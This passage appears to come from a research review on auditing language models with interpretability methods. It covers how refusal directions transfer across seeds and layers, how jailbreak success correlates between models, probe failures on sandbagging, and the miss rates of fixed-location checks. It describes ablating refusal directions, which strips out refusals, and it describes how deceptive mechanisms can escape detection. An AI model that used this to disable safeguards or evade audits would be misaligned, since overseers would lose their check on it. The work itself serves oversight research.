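| 1 | 22–25% | 95–97% | 43–51% |
| 2 | 28–30% | 80–98% | 92–95% |
| 3 | 27–28% | 88–98% | 90–95% |

The fixed location worked well for the second and third runs. In the first run, it would have suggested that the direction controlled only part of the model's refusals, when a direction from a nearby layer and another token removed nearly all of them. (For all four models from the first run, the researchers had to drop the check on harmless prompts to find a best location.)

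Refusal directions from different pretraining runs were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of −0.02, compared with 0.95 for models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their safety training. The choice of prompts can't explain this gap, since *RAS* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.94 between refusal directions built from different sets of prompts. The pretraining run therefore seems to determine the refusal direction, even though the OLMo-3 result suggests that this direction is barely present before safety training.

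Ablating a direction taken from another run had almost no effect. Applying a rotation fitted between the two runs first raised the effect to an average of 90% of that from ablating the model's own direction, and the result met the researchers' standard for success in 11 of 12 models. A rotation fitted on mismatched prompts achieved only 4%. Chang and colleagues caution that the rotated direction may not be the one the model uses, because some rotated directions worked well despite being only loosely aligned with the model's own direction.

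An auditor should treat a model retrained from the same seed as a new model. Chang and colleagues compared which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) worked on each model. The success rates correlated at 0.98 between models from the same pretraining run and 0.81 between models from different seeds. When they repeated a pretraining run twice from its original seed, the correlation was only 0.84, probably because tiny differences in how processors carry out calculations grow during training.

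### A different architecture

For models with different numbers of layers, the auditor can try the same relative depth. Arditi and colleagues' results show how rough this guide is for refusal:

| Family | Relative depth of the chosen direction, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.63, 0.53, 0.58, 0.78 |
| Yi | 0.63, 0.62 |
| Gemma | 0.56, 0.50 |
| Llama 2 | 0.44, 0.65, 0.26 |
| Llama 3 | 0.38, 0.31 |

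An auditor who looked only at relative depths of 0.4 to 0.6 would have missed the chosen layer in eight of the 13 models. Even among the Llama 2 models, the chosen layer ranged from about a quarter to two thirds of the way through. Some of this spread may come from the selection rule, which picks one layer even if several work almost equally well. The rule also excluded the last fifth of each model, so the table can't show whether a later layer would have worked better.

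Deception probes also tend to work best near the middle of the network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work by Long and colleagues on models instructed to answer incorrectly. Probes predicted the models' answers best around layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, relative depths of 0.44 and 0.50.

*Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe trained on a Qwen model at a relative depth of 0.65 also worked on Phi-3 and SmolLM2, which come from other developers. To make the models comparable, *Rift* described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 shared prompts. Controls for answer length gave mixed results across families, so the probe may have relied partly on length.

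In models that reason in writing before answering, refusal depends on both the residual stream and the written reasoning, according to *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026). Steering the activations worked less well if the reasoning text stayed the same. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) looks for refusal directions both at the end of the prompt and within the reasoning. An auditor who had found the refusal mechanism in an older chat model could search every layer of a reasoning model at the end of the prompt and still miss part of the mechanism.

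### How often a fixed check misses

We can use an invented example to estimate how much effort an auditor would waste by looking in the wrong place. Suppose the mechanism depends on one attention head in a model with 24 layers of 16 heads, and the auditor has to check a retrained copy. In the copy, the main head has a 50% chance of being in the same layer, a 35% chance of being in one of the two neighbouring layers, and a 15% chance of being further away. Its position within the layer is random.

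The auditor tests a head by ablating it and checking whether the behaviour changes. The test detects the right head 90% of the time and wrongly flags any other head 1% of the time. If the auditor tests only the same-numbered head in the same layer, the chance of finding the mechanism is

0.5 × 1/16 × 0.9 ≈ 0.028

so this check misses it about 97% of the time. Testing all 16 heads in the layer raises the chance of success to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

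Testing more heads also produces more false alarms. If the copy doesn't have the mechanism, the chance of flagging at least one of *n* heads is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Where the auditor looks | Heads tested | Chance of missing the mechanism | Chance of a false alarm in a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same head | 1 | 97% | 1% |
| Same layer | 16 | 55% | 15% |
| Same layer and its neighbours | 48 | 24% | 38% |
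| All layers | 384 | 10% | 98% |
| All layers, with every flagged head retested | 384 | 19% | 4% |

A single pass over the whole model is almost useless as a yes-or-no test, because it flags about four harmless heads on average. Retesting the flagged heads on new prompts removes most of these false alarms. If the errors in the two tests are independent, both tests flag a given harmless head only once in 10,000 times. The full search with retesting then has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single pass over the expected layer.

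The errors won't be fully independent. For instance, ablating a head that the model needs for ordinary grammar could disrupt refusal on any set of prompts. The auditor can catch many such cases by checking whether the ablation also damages unrelated tasks, much as Arditi and colleagues checked the effect on harmless prompts.

The 90% detection rate is probably too generous if several heads share the work, because removing one of them may change little.

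Testing only the head where the parent model has the mechanism works much better for a fine-tuned descendant. If the mechanism stays in that head 95% of the time and the test detects it there 90% of the time, the test misses it about 15% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.9), with a 1% chance of a false alarm. An auditor can reasonably start with that head and search more widely if the test finds nothing.

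### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

Suppose the auditor initially thinks the retrained copy is as likely to have the mechanism as not. If a check misses the mechanism with probability *m*, and we ignore false alarms, the probability that it is there after a negative result is

*m*/(*m* + 1)

A negative result at the expected head lowers the probability that the mechanism is present from 50% to 49%, and a negative result across the expected layer lowers it to 35%. A negative result from the full search with retesting lowers it to 16%, which is more useful but far from proof that the mechanism is absent.

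A check can also fail when it looks at the right layer. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used deception datasets from a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They trained a probe on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using examples of deception in role-play, then tested it on other kinds of deception, including sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. On sandbagging, the probe scored a random deceptive answer above a random honest one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 87% at the same layer, so the layer contained the information, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction for detecting it.

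Ablation is better evidence than a probe because it tests whether the behaviour depends on a component. An auditor who removes a direction from every layer at once doesn't need to know which layer writes it, but a negative result is informative only if the direction is the right one.

The auditor can use positive controls to estimate how often a search misses. Someone else fine-tunes hidden behaviours into copies of the model, and the auditor searches the copies without knowing what to expect. If the search finds the mechanism in 20 out of 20 copies, its miss rate for behaviours of this kind is probably below 14% (with 95% confidence). At a miss rate of 14%, a negative result would lower the probability that the mechanism is present from 50% to about 12%.

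Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, so auditors could miss a larger share of the latter. If Nadaf is right, planted misalignment relies on structure the model already had. That would make it a more realistic test, but only for mechanisms that use the same structure.

It is also useful to test copies without the behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned a model on good medical advice and replaced the same five heads that they had replaced in the model trained on harmful medical advice. The good-advice model's preference between aligned and misaligned answers barely changed.

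Testing several pretraining seeds helps too, but a few may not reveal rare differences. Chang and colleagues built a "harm direction" in each of 75 pretraining runs by comparing activations at the last token of harmful and harmless instructions. In 71 runs, the last token explained nearly all the variation along the direction. In the other four, it explained almost none, and the researchers don't know what the direction represents there. An auditor who examined three random runs would have an 85% chance of missing all four.

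The 71 runs that agreed were also misleading. Of the harmful instructions used to build the direction, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The harm direction therefore seems to have measured mostly how the instruction ended. Repeating the analysis on more seeds would have made the mistaken result look more convincing, because all the runs shared the same flawed prompts.

### Whether auditors need consistency across runs

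Bali and colleagues call the robustness of circuits across runs an "essential yet underappreciated prerequisite for scalable oversight", meaning supervision that keeps working as AI systems become too capable or numerous for people to check directly. They worry that a circuit found in one run may be an accident of that run. For example, they argue that a circuit in a model trained on disease data shouldn't count as an explanation of the disease unless it reappears across seeds.

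This is a good standard for claims about diseases, or about transformers in general, but an auditor usually has to judge one particular model. A deployed model with a deceptive circuit is deceptive even if the circuit arose only because of an unlucky seed.

Trott considers two objections. One is that interpretability is about individual models, so it doesn't matter whether findings generalise. The other is that automated search can quickly find the circuits in each new model. Trott replies that researchers do seem to want general claims, and that near-universal circuits would make their work much more manageable. Even with fully automated search, they would need a theory of what makes two models alike and a vocabulary to describe the differences.

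Scientists have good reasons to study whether circuits generalise, but those reasons don't show that an auditor needs circuits to stay in the same place. The more practical concern is whether the auditor can trust the search method, and the evidence for that comes from models where someone already knows the answer. The method needs to succeed at a consistent rate. If it finds planted behaviours in nine out of ten models, it is useful even if the behaviours are in a different layer each time.

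Knowing the usual layer would still shorten an auditor's search and help them notice when a model is unusual. But testing stability across seeds is rarely practical for the largest models. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-weight models from different starting weights, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each. Trott acknowledges that most models have no alternative seeds to study, and suggests using open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2.

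In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, which researchers should study from the top down. Their approach would have auditors study patterns of activity across many neurons instead of small circuits, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule. They cite an analysis of DeepMind's 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, which took months to find the components involved in one task. Those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. They also point out that models often keep much of their behaviour after someone removes entire layers.

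The refusal results mostly support their choice of what to study, since a direction can transfer between pretraining runs after a rotation and there is no reason to expect a head number to do so. Their claim that the returns from mechanistic interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" is harder to defend after the 2026 work on neurons. Studying directions also has problems. The deception probe failed on a new kind of deception, and Mistral-7B's refusal direction stopped controlling refusal while still resembling the original.

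Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that a short explanation of a model leaves out the edge cases where risks often arise. The same objection applies to explanations based on one direction. Chang and colleagues tested how much one direction explains in pairs of models from different pretraining runs. For each jailbreak prompt, they adjusted the strength of one model's activation along its refusal direction to match the other model. This removed about half of the difference in which jailbreaks worked on each model, measured against the agreement between models from the same run. An auditor who monitored only that direction would therefore have missed about half of what made the two models fail on different prompts.
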